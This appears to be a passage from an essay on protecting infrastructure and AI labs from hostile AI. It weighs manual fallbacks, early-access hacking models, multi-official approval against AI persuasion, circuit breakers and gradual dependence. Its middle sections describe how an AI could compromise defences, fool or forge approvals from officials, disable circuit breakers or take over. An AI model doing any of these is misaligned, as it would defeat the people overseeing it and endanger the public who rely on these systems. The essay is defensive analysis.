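Power grids can be operated manually, an advantage that newer systems tend to lack. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and crews restored it within hours by driving to substations and operating the switches by hand. Many American banks keep copies of customer accounts in vaults that are separate from their networks. Those copies would preserve people's balances but wouldn't keep payments working during an outage.

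Hospitals resemble the care homes because they have to stay open to patients, suppliers and visiting staff, and because they run old equipment that is hard to update. In 2017 the WannaCry worm disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 National Health Service trusts, although the attack did not target any of them.

AI laboratories have the fewest things to guard, and Somani and colleagues recommend that governments strengthen the protection of model weights. But a laboratory's security has to contain AI agents as well as keep thieves out, and the agents start inside the boundary, unlike the foxes that a reserve's fence keeps out. Once a copy of the weights is stolen, it can't be made secret again.

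In 2026 AI companies began giving selected defenders early access to models that are good at hacking, so they could find and fix security holes first. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview in April, through Project Glasswing. In September OpenAI gave only a small group access to GPT-6 Astra's full hacking abilities, and planned to widen access through a programme called Daybreak. Like vaccination before an epidemic, these programmes reduce the chance that any single hacking attempt succeeds.

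A head start is worth most to organisations that can act on what they learn. The US National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) finds that AI could help defenders work faster and more consistently, but the Academies expect recent advances to favour attackers in the near term. AI can more easily speed up the search for security holes than the work of checking alerts, coordinating teams and repairing complicated systems. Patches also show attackers where the holes were. An early-access programme may therefore make a large software company safer, but could leave a hospital that takes a year to install the patch worse off for much of that year.

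### When the threat can reach the guards

Everything so far assumes that the threat can't take over the defences. Rats don't influence rangers' decisions, and the COVID-19 virus infected carers but didn't make them drop their precautions. HIV is closer to the AI case because it destroys cells that coordinate the body's response to infection.

An AI might compromise the defences through software. The National Academies warn that AI security tools may create new vulnerabilities in the systems they are supposed to protect. A country that used the same model to guard its grid, banks and hospitals would have all three exposed at once if the model had a flaw or helped the attacker.

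An AI might also persuade people to help it. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a reply to Vermeer and Heitzenrater, describes an early experiment in which the player acting as a superintelligence often won. The reply suggests this may have helped convince safety researchers that constraining a superintelligence was hopeless. Vermeer and Heitzenrater answer that persuasion is uncertain and risks discovery, and that a protected system can require several people to agree before anything happens.

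Suppose an AI has a 20 per cent chance of fooling any one official, and each official is reachable in an emergency 90 per cent of the time. If an action needs approval from any three of five officials, the AI fools enough of them only about 6 per cent of the time, and at least three are reachable about 99 per cent of the time. Both figures are better than those for a single official. But they hold only if the officials' mistakes are independent, and one convincing forgery of an emergency might fool all five.

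Gruetzemacher suggests circuit breakers for cases in which people have already lost the ability to carry out containment measures. These would act automatically at extreme thresholds. Their sensors and switches would have to be beyond the AI's reach, or it could disable them or trigger them itself to cause a blackout.

He also describes "slow capture", in which institutions come to depend on AI over many years and people lose the skills to manage without it. The AI doesn't have to breach any boundary, because people adopt it willingly. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* similarly discusses how society could drift into a "state of vulnerability". A working off switch is little use to a hospital that can no longer treat patients without the system. Regular practice at working without AI would help, but it costs money every year and looks wasteful as long as nothing goes wrong.

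Ordinary defences still have a reasonable chance against the agents of 2026. Hugging Face noticed its intruders and locked them out without knowing what they were. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about a far more capable system that would find a way in that nobody had thought to guard. Physical limits can make a particular code unbreakable, but engineers may still have missed a way around it. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about what such a system could do, there may be no safe asset.
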